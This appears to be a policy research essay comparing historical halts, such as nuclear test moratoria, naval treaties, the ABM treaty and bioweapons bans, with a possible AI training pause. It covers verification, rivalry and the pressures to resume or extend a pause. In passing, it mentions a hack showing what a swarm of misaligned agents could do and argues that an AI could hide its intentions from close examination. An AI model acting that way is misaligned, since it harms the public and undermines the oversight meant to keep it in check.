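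Thirty years of stewardship have helped keep the arsenal reliable and have also given the laboratories tools for building new weapons, so warhead development has continued. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) describes how the agency will sustain the stockpile without explosive tests, and also covers a new warhead, the W93. Williams told Congress that the NNSA would no longer define itself solely as a scientific stewardship organisation and would concentrate on production. The budget request includes $8.8 billion to modernise production, almost twice the amount for research and engineering.

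The government also stayed partly ready to test. Its recent plans have allowed six to ten months to prepare a simple test and two to three years for one with full instruments. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia and China also keep readiness programmes, and all three countries still run experiments at their old test sites.

### Accusations below the limit of detection

Some American suspicion of Russian and Chinese nuclear testing persisted after 1996. In August 1997, officials suspected a Russian test near the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres away, and that November the CIA accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) traces suspicions about China to a congressional committee in 1999 and cites a bipartisan commission that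 discussed Russian and Chinese testing in 2009. In 2019, American officials said that Russia was probably not keeping to its moratorium.

Because of these accusations, specialists kept debating the question for two decades, but successive governments did not resume testing or get the treaty ratified. This suggests that suspicion between rivals does not reliably produce urgency.

The most specific accusation came on February 6, 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The speech, which the conference published with a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, quotes a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé. Writing during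 the first moratorium, Iklé argued that the consequences of a violation matter more than its detection.

China denied the charge. The Star Tribune reported that China's ambassador called it a pretext for American tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the test ban, confirmed two very small seismic events on that date, but The Washington Times (2026) noted that they seemed to fall below roughly 500 tons, the smallest nuclear blast his network can identify.

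The numbers show why the evidence can't settle the matter. American officials gave the signal a magnitude of 2.76, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. For an explosion packed tightly into hard rock, seismologists often use the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

which gives a yield of about six tons, close to the ten tons that Kimball reports as the American estimate. If a cavity made the signal 70 times smaller, as in 1966, the real explosion would have been about 400 tons. The formula is less reliable for events this small, and no cavity in China need behave like one in Mississippi. The same signal could come from a minor experiment or a useful weapons test, or from a small earthquake or a chemical explosion.

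Inspectors on the ground could probably learn more. The test-ban treaty allows inspections at short notice, but only once it formally takes effect. Such inspections might have helped the United States investigate the violation it accuses China of, but the United States never ratified the treaty.

### President Trump's instruction

On October 29, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes (quoted in Deep Cuts, *Preserving the Test Moratorium*, 2026). The order surprised the people who would have to carry it out, because nuclear explosions are the job of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the Department of Energy, not the Department of War.

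Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said Trump meant "non-critical" tests, which the United States was already doing. CNN then reported that Wright, Williams and laboratory officials planned to tell the White House that explosive tests weren't tenable. According to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, Russian President Putin promised reciprocal measures and reportedly asked for options to resume testing. The article also cites Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, who says low-yield tests would provide extra information but the stockpile doesn't need them.

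Leading figures in the American weapons programme wanted to resume testing in 1961, but their successors tried to prevent it in 2025. By then they had a substitute for testing and the most to lose if every country started again. Experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025), a Defense News article, agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. China has carried out 45 known tests, and the United States more than 1,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* makes the same argument in its title.

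The agency nevertheless included the instruction in its plans. In a memo of February 11, 2026, it told the laboratories to carry out the president's directive on testing and listed this among objectives achievable by the end of 2028, according to *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity* (Salem, 2026). Later that month, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said "equal basis" meant matching what China or Russia did, not returning to multi-megaton explosions, but he gave no date, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*.

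ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) found no separate funding for nuclear tests in a $27.4 billion request for weapons spending. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* that some Republican Senate offices considered a measure to improve readiness for very small explosions, but that the Senate's defence committee took up no amendments on testing. By contrast, a proposal that members filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have required 180 days' notice and a vote of Congress before any test.

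Existing law is a weak barrier to resuming American tests because it bans them only until a foreign state conducts one. The Washington Times (2025) argues that a restatement of that wording in the 2026 defence bill permits resumption, because North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. On a plain reading, India's tests in 1998 had already met the condition in the original law. If so, the halt has depended on policy rather than law for most of its duration.

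Suspicion has meanwhile led the United States to fund better detection, as it did in 1959, when scientists went into a Louisiana salt mine to study how to detect decoupled explosions. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel and measured the results with seismometers, gas samplers and other instruments. NNSA (2026) says the purpose was to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions, the kind it believes China used.

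Diplomacy has also progressed slightly. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Hruby had suggested a similar arrangement in 2023 that would include Russia and place radiation detectors at each country's subcritical experiments. Arms control advocates had been asking for such measures since 2005, and the accusation may finally have made governments interested.

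The halt still held in early December 2026, 13 months after Trump's instruction, and the United States had neither announced a test nor set a public date for one. RT's *Захарова* (2026) reported that Russia said in September it was keeping to its own moratorium and called the instruction a direct threat to it. In October, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) stated that no country was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations.

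### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Seismometers can detect an ordinary nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but after thirty years of monitoring there is still a range of small events that nobody can identify with confidence. A training run would be harder to detect, because inside a data centre it looks much like any other heavy use of chips. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips, with the limits described in the last section. An AI pause would therefore probably produce more ambiguous evidence than the test moratoria have, and more accusations.

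Nuclear tests have also become easier to detect over time. The monitoring network that the Geneva experts proposed in 1958 would have struggled to identify explosions below five kilotons, while the present one can identify explosions about a tenth that size. Cheats now have better simulations, but an explosion of a given size still produces roughly the same shock. Violations of an AI pause would instead become harder to detect, because better algorithms would let cheats use fewer chips.

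A country would gain less from a secret nuclear test than it might from a secret training run during an AI pause. Warhead design was already mature by 1992, and a few hidden explosions with yields in the hundreds of tons would not let China disarm the United States or stop it from retaliating. American officials could suspect cheating for decades without believing that they had only months to respond. The nuclear halt may have lasted because so little depended on whether the accusations were true. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the response window starts at 12 months and shrinks, so suspicion of a rival would be more likely to become urgent than it was after 1996.

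Conditions during the testing halt that ended in 1961 were closer to those in AI development. Weapon designs were still improving quickly, both sides expected to learn a lot from new tests, and the halt broke down in less than three years. But it had no treaty or inspectors, so it is unclear how much fast progress contributed to the breakdown and how much weak rules did.

Both halts faced almost no commercial pressure. Private contractors managed some of the weapons laboratories, but the government was their only customer. Congress could make up for the loss of tests by paying the same scientists to do other work. Compensating AI companies this way would be much harder. The $4.6 billion that Williams requested for a year of research and engineering is less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

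## Other halted technologies, with and without active rivals

During both nuclear test halts, weapons research kept advancing and the nuclear powers kept watching one another, so those cases can't show whether progress or rivalry does more to keep a pause urgent. Of five other halts, three (battleships, missile defences and biological weapons) also had both improving technology and a rival to worry about, though governments did not always see what the rival was doing. In the other two, human cloning and supersonic airliners, the technology improved but no government feared that a rival's progress would leave it defenceless.

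### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

The United States, Britain and Japan came out of the First World War with plans for battleships they could barely afford. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty* attributes the conference of 1921–22 to fear of another war, hope that limits would keep the peace, and demands to save money at home. The treaty stopped nearly all battleship building for ten years and capped new ships at 35,000 tons. It allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt to the end of 1936.

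Suspicion began before the first treaty was signed. American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams during the conference and learned the worst terms Tokyo would accept, according to the article *Washington Naval Treaty*. For most of the next two decades, officers at the US Naval War College simulated wars against Japan, while Japanese officers planned for a war against the United States.

Much of the effort moved into ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Countries could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. No navy wanted to build cruisers below the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so the maximum became the standard and a race in cruisers began. The treaty's limits on aircraft carriers were generous. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, the United States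 and Britain could each have 135,000 tons of carriers in total and Japan 81,000, and countries could finish some half-built battleships and battle cruisers as carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, Akagi and Kaga, later launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

The London treaty closed part of this gap. It set tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, again with smaller totals for Japan, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Governments clearly still cared about the subject, but not equally. In Japan, the treaty caused a political crisis, and a nationalist shot the prime minister that November. In the United States, Congress paid for so few ships that the navy stayed below its treaty allowance, and it did not authorise building up to that allowance until 1934. Both countries faced the same rivalry and the same improvements in aircraft and engines, but Japan was more dissatisfied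 with the terms, which made it resemble the follower in Gan's model that gains little from restraint.

Japan demanded equal limits, failed to get them, and announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Other navies were ready to build when the limits expired. Britain started two battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day it could. France was already over its limit but started a battleship less than three weeks before the treaty expired, and dismissed British objections by pointing to the naval agreement Britain had signed with Germany. In November 1937 Japan began the Yamato, which would weigh more than 60,000 tons, and hid the work behind screens. When Japan refused to say in 1938 whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons, the United States, Britain and France raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

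Rivalry did preserve urgency in this case, at least in Japan, but Japan responded by building cruisers and carriers, and then new battleships. Aircraft had improved enormously by 1934, yet Japan left the naval treaties mainly over status and the size of the fleet it was allowed. Under a cap on AI training, rivals would probably race to deploy huge numbers of permitted systems, much as navies raced to build cruisers.

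### Missile defence, 1972 to 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. As amended in 1974, it allowed each country 100 interceptors at one site and banned both from developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles (Aldridge and Maust, *SALT Implications of BMD Options*, 1980). Research stayed legal, and the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1973* (1977) concluded that the agreements had little effect on the Army's development programme.

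There was good reason to expect urgency to last in this case. President Nixon had approved the American system, Safeguard, in response to the Soviet one around Moscow (Carnegie Endowment, 2000). The Soviet Union kept its system under the treaty and continued testing new ones. Sensors and computers were improving quickly on both sides.

American interest collapsed anyway. In 1980 dollars, Aldridge and Maust put spending on missile defence development and the technology behind it at about $1 billion a year in the late 1960s. By 1980, it had fallen by more than three quarters. They estimate that the United States had outspent the Soviet Union by two to one on developing systems, and that by 1980 the Soviet Union might be outspending it by five to one. Nearly all of that tenfold swing came from an eightfold American cut, because the same figures imply that Soviet spending grew by only about a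 quarter. (The Soviet numbers are rough, since they estimate what the same work would have cost in the United States.)

Specialists met at Harvard in November 1979 to discuss the results. *U.S. Arms Control Objectives and the Implications for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Center for Science and International Affairs, 1980), the record of their symposium, describes nearly eight years in which missile defence was no longer an important strategic issue. The United States had dismantled its only site and not fired an interceptor since 1975. Almost all the participants agreed that the country needed a vigorous research programme, both to discourage the Soviet Union from breaking out of the treaty and to have something ready if it did. Several thought the existing programme was barely enough.

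The Army's missile defence technology centre, which had an obvious interest in bigger budgets, paid for the symposium, but the spending figures support the complaint. However, Safeguard had also been a disappointment. Its radars were vulnerable and expensive, and even before the treaty was signed, many people doubted it would work. The figures therefore don't show that people simply forgot about the Soviet Union.

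Interest revived around 1980. The symposium's record attributes this to growing Soviet strategic power, new military technology, falling expectations of arms control, and doubts about the reasoning behind the treaty. Engineers had become better at telling warheads from decoys and at protecting sensors. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1980* (1983) lists infrared sensor flights, interceptors that would destroy warheads without a nuclear explosion, and research on particle beams, in a budget of about $340 million. Two years later, the budget was almost $600 million, and President Reagan had not yet announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme usually credited with the revival.

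So technical progress and rivalry probably restored urgency, but only after most of a decade. That is longer than the entire AI pause Gan models.

The revival also made it harder to distinguish preparing for a breakout from ending the restraint. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* urged the United States to build a defence at the one site the treaty allowed, both as a hedge against a Soviet breakout and as the first part of a nationwide system, which the treaty banned.

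#### An exit after the rivalry had cooled

The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American officials identified it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when its relations with Russia were much better. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said that the greatest threats to both countries now came from terrorists and rogue states, and described a new and more hopeful relationship with Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* explains that the treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

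Spending also continued after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the original rival. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* describes steady growth through the 1990s, but the yearly figures in the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* are less even. Congress provided $4.1 billion for 1992, the first full budget year after the Soviet collapse began, then $2.8 billion for 1994 and $4.8 billion for 2001. Missiles in North Korea and elsewhere had given the programme a new purpose.

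Better relations may have made leaving easier, because the United States had less reason to fear how Russia would respond. An AI pause between the United States and China could end similarly if their main worry became a third country or a terrorist group, and they trusted each other enough not to panic when one of them restarted.

### Biological weapons and the rival nobody saw clearly

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and production of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The United States ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. Between those dates, the Soviet Union set up a huge secret weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

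The science was advancing quickly, since researchers had just learned to move genes between organisms. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the book of the same name, recounts that Soviet scientists spent years trying to create a virus with genetic material from more than one organism.

Western governments had some reason for suspicion. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the CIA suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory. Western experts disagreed about the official story, although an obituary in The Guardian (2001) claims that they never accepted it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s and only later led the investigation that confirmed a leak. The American government weakened its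 case in 1981, when it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that fell on South-East Asia as "yellow rain". Scientists found that many of the samples were bee droppings.

Even people who suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme had little idea of its size. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the programme he revealed was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. British officials knew so little about him that they were cautious about his account at first.

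Confirmation didn't cause much public alarm either. The American and British governments raised the matter with Soviet leaders in private, partly because they didn't want to damage Mikhail Gorbachev. The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik more than three years after his defection and noted that the British press had never printed his name before. Officials who discover a breakout can therefore have good reasons to keep it quiet, and if they do, the discovery won't sustain public concern.

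Suspicion did lead to some defensive work. The US Army kept a medical institute to research vaccines and treatments, and its funding for biological defence grew several-fold in the 1980s. But that funding started very low and stayed far below US spending on missile defence. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five Americans, led to far more preparation than two decades of suspicion about the largest biological weapons programme in history. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions within about two years. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at the Army's own institute had sent the letters.

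Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, until a tour of American sites in December 1991 turned up nothing. So scientists kept working for almost two decades against a rival that had stopped. It's hard to know how much this belief mattered to the leadership, because even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know why the highest officials made their decisions. It may have been a motive or just a convenient thing to tell the staff, but in either case it supported weapons work rather than safety.

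### Cloning and supersonic flight

Human reproductive cloning means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. It became a political issue in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning. The US House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. The United Nations gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005.

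Public attention then faded much as Downs would predict, although the technology kept improving. Scientists in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. A team in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018, which revived the debate only briefly. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even in countries without a specific ban.

Human reproductive cloning is about as close as any of these cases comes to technical progress without rivalry, and that progress did not keep the issue urgent. The halt didn't depend on urgency, because few people want a cloned child, attempts would probably cause many miscarriages and deformities, and a country that allowed them would gain no military advantage. Frontier AI has enormous commercial demand, so an AI pause that people had stopped thinking about would face much more pressure to end than the halt in cloning does.

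The United States had foreign rivals in supersonic airliners when it banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Britain and France were already flying prototypes of Concorde, and the Soviet Union had its own airliner. The United States imposed the ban because of the sonic boom, the thunder-like noise that a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole path. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had tested the public's tolerance for the noise in the 1960s and 1970s and met a furious reaction. But Concorde was a commercial competitor and no threat to American security, and it last flew in 2003.

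Most of the public probably forgot about the ban, but the FAA kept returning to the subject. According to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency asked for information on future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed noise standards in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. It updated its policy in 2008, Congress told it to take the lead on new standards in 2018, and it simplified test-flight permits in 2021. None of this amounted to urgency, and the FAA lists no action between the 1994 withdrawal and the 2008 update.

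Meanwhile, engineers worked on keeping the boom from reaching the ground. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, the atmosphere can bend the boom upwards before it gets there. NASA measured this effect, and the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025. The FAA had said in 1973 that flights without a boom on the ground might become possible, so companies knew what they would have to show. The ban thus encouraged a kind of preparation that was not motivated by fear.

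President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban in June 2025. Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* (2025) reports that the order aimed to restore American leadership in supersonic aviation, so rivalry returned as an argument for lifting the ban. The order did not itself lift the ban, and the FAA proposed a replacement only in June 2026. The proposed rule would allow supersonic flight if the pressure from any boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level. Public comments closed on August 17, and later that month DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, described the rule as still pending. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) notes that a bill in Congress addresses the same issue, and that the president's order sets a June 2027 deadline for final noise standards. The FAA doesn't expect anyone to seek approval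 for a new airliner based on this first rule alone.

### Comparing the halts

The table adds the two nuclear test halts to these five cases. "Attention" here means attention from governments as well as the public.

| Halt | What kept improving | Suspicion of a rival | Attention and money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Warhead designs | High | High | Soviet Union resumed |
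| Nuclear tests, since 1992 | Simulation | Lasting, but rarely urgent | Low attention, billions for substitutes | Still holds |
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Aircraft, engines, guns | High | High in Japan, low in the US until 1934 | Japan left and a race followed |
| Missile defence, 1972–2002 | Sensors, computers, interceptors | High at times, low by the end | Low for about eight years, then high | US left |
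| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Genetic engineering | Patchy in the West | Little Western defence work until 2001 | Treaty survives a huge violation |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | Work on embryos and animals | None | High until about 2005, then low | Still holds |
| US overland supersonic flight, since 1973 | Control of sonic booms | Commercial only | Low, with occasional revivals | Repeal proposed in 2026 |

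Rivalry and technical progress together do not always keep a halted technology urgent, as missile defence in the 1970s shows. American naval spending in the 1920s also suggests this. Rivalry may still make it easier for attention to return. Battleships and missile defence both regained attention and large amounts of funding, and nothing comparable has happened with cloning.

Seven cases can't show how often this happens or how long a lull usually lasts. They are also famous, and a forgotten halt would be unlikely to make the list, so the table may exaggerate how long attention lasts. Secret programmes that nobody has exposed are missing too.

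Rivalry is also hard to separate from military importance. Every halt in the table with a feared rival concerns a weapon or a defence against one, while cloning and airliners have little military value. If officials pay more attention to weapons whether or not there is a rival, some of the apparent effect of rivalry is due to military importance. A better test would be a militarily decisive technology that kept improving with no feared rival, but there seems to be no historical example.

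As with nuclear testing after 1992, no rival was likely to gain a decisive lead within months in any of the five new cases. Battleships took years to build, and a working missile defence would have taken longer, so American officials could neglect it for eight years and still have time to recover.

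## When urgency becomes pressure to resume, or a refusal to resume

The United States neglected a rival for years in missile defence, but officials could not safely do the same during an AI pause with a response window of months. A growing overhang could give a worried government a reason to end the pause, so as not to come second, or to keep extending it, for fear of what would happen when it ended.

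### The argument for getting there first

Each month a training cap lasts, Gan's window shrinks and whoever breaks out first stands to gain more. People who want to resume training can also make waiting look like falling behind a rival, and for that they need only show that the rival could be cheating.

The United States may lose ground during a pause, depending on how the treaty defines the cap. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a treaty capped everyone at the level of the best American systems, Chinese developers could legally train up to that level and eliminate the American lead. If the treaty instead froze each country at its own level, the lead would survive, but China would have to agree to stay behind for as long as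 the pause lasted.

Companies have a similar problem. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* expected a cap on the largest training runs to reduce the leading developers' head start, because newer firms could learn what the leaders already knew and race them once the cap ended. Investors would presumably add to the pressure. Amodei, who doesn't want a pause, has said in an interview that he was going against many trillions of dollars of capital by proposing even slight restraint.

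### The debate of September 2026

Politicians publicly argued for racing after the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that set off the debate, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face hack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could spread across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

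The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Elon Musk also backed the call.

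House Speaker Mike Johnson responded by telling CNN on September 13 that Congress had to resist an "emergency moratorium" because "China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he repeated the point two days later and added that losing the lead would affect the security of every American family. Johnson was rejecting a moratorium, but Amodei's essay had proposed only slower progress.

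Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. He rejected a transnational regulator, but expected President Trump and President Xi to "make commitments to one another" when they met in Washington later that month.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been making the China argument for months. In June, Seth (2026) reported his view in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. A few days before Amodei's essay, Bessent told an audience at a Breitbart event that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). After the essay, he put the responsibility for safety on the companies, and *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that he refused to let the government become their "liability shield".

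So Johnson and Bessent both left slowing down to companies that compete with one another. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht explains why that is unlikely to be enough. The companies would have to agree on what counts as a slower pace and how to check it. The government would then have to remove legal obstacles to their cooperation and bind any company that refused to join. Leicht judged that Trump wasn't interested and that Congress probably wouldn't act in time. He also noted an argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Fear of China can therefore speed up AI even if no official orders a race, because it gives the government a reason not to help companies that would rather slow down together.

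#### Limits of the China argument

The China argument did not stop the two governments from talking. Within a month, Bessent both described losing to China as the end of everything and welcomed talks with China about the dangers of AI. On September 16, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* his statement that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China at talks that weekend. In early October, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* a plan for the two countries to warn each other in an emergency.

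The argument has also failed to settle disputes inside the United States, where residents apparently still object to higher electricity bills despite warnings about China. Trump has aimed similar warnings at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development, but *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* reports that state lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace. Pennsylvania's governor, for example, ordered developers seeking state permits to make binding commitments on energy prices and the environment.

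But many people who want restraint accept that the race limits how far it can go. Amy Kremer, a Republican critic of the rapid expansion of data centres, asked for guardrails that would still make sure China didn't win.

These are arguments against starting a pause, so they can't show how the same people would behave in the third year of one. A pause might begin only after a disaster that changed their minds. If both countries had joined and inspectors were working, Johnson could no longer assume that China was moving ahead, and would have to argue that it was cheating or about to leave. Still, he made his argument within days of the essay. Anyone who wanted to end a pause could reuse it, and a single ambiguous inspection report might make it persuasive.

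### How Chinese commentators read the call

Many in China saw the American debate as an argument about how to hold China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, quotes several experts who saw this motive in both the companies that wanted to slow down and the politicians who didn't. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought American firms were nervous because Chinese models had improved so fast. "No company will actually slow down," Ma predicted, because each wanted the others to do it. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't bought them an overwhelming lead.

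Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion. Qi notes that he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese developers who copied American models through distillation. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China and other adversaries might not slow down. Beijing could see the proposal as a request to slow down from a country that was already trying to slow China by other means.

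Leicht's co-author Scott Singer doubts that Beijing's rejection is permanent. He expects that it may change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is some reason for optimism about starting a pause, but it may not help sustain one. If training stopped, Chinese developers would have no stronger models that might show such signs, and the officials they had persuaded might become doubtful again.

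The two governments could also disagree about every extension. If the United States still had a lead, Chinese officials could see an American request for another year as containment. If the cap had let China catch up, American officials could say that China was using the pause to erase their advantage. Proof that nobody was training in secret wouldn't remove these suspicions, because they would come from the terms of the treaty. Japan's complaint about its share of battleships was also about treaty terms, and it lasted through more than a decade of compliance with the limits on those ships.

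### Reasons to resume that don't need a rival

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. (He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.) Only the first reason is about rivals. Under a perfectly verified pause, people would still want the benefits, and successful safety research would strengthen the third reason.

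The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to measure what waiting costs the people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk afterwards, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching superintelligence at once, as opposed to never, raises the expected quality-adjusted lifespan of people now alive if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

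x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If the quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would fall to about 33 percent.

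The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and someone who cares about future generations should tolerate much less risk. It also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay during which safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety research advances at a middling rate. People could therefore argue for ending a pause either because researchers have already solved the problem or because they are making so little progress that waiting gains little.

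This pressure would be strongest among people who are old, sick or living hard lives now, because they have the most to gain from an early launch. The young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In a long pause, patients and their families could become an important group in favour of resuming, and their case wouldn't depend on competition with China.

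Existing AI might weaken that pressure. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years without stronger AI. Waiting as long as 50 years might then be worthwhile, since most people could expect to live to see the launch. A pause that let developers apply current models to medicine would therefore be easier to sustain than one that restricted the models' use.

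### Why a government might keep extending the pause

In the 2023 pause debate, Matthew Barnett argued instead that people would foresee the jump in capability at the end of a pause, and might therefore keep renewing the pause or lift it only very slowly. (This is a different Barnett from the one who estimated the compute behind algorithmic innovations.) Matthew Barnett gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade.

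Barnett had another reason to expect extensions. If developers must prove a new system safe before building it, they may never be able to, because an AI could hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. He doubted that anyone could supply such proof within decades without a breakthrough in understanding how the systems work. Other groups, such as workers who feared for their jobs, might also take over the cause, and they would have no reason to drop it when the safety problem was solved.

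Barnett divides earlier moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became bans. Scientists' 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments ended quickly, as did the American government's 2014 halt to funding for research that makes certain viruses more dangerous. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium became a ban. The government announced a three-month suspension after the Fukushima accident, and within months decided to close all the country's nuclear plants. Barnett also counts the 1958 halt to nuclear testing as one that became a ban, although it collapsed in 1961, two years before the test ban treaty.

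In the two halts that ended quickly, officials and scientists wrote rules under which the work could restart, without having to prove that every future experiment was safe. The rules were containment standards for recombinant DNA and a review procedure for the virus research. An AI pause might lack comparable rules.

None of these cases tests Barnett's main mechanism. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and an earlier plan to phase out its reactors, and it did not keep them closed for fear of a sudden jump in what they could do. The German case is evidence that a temporary halt can become permanent, but not that overhang would be the cause.

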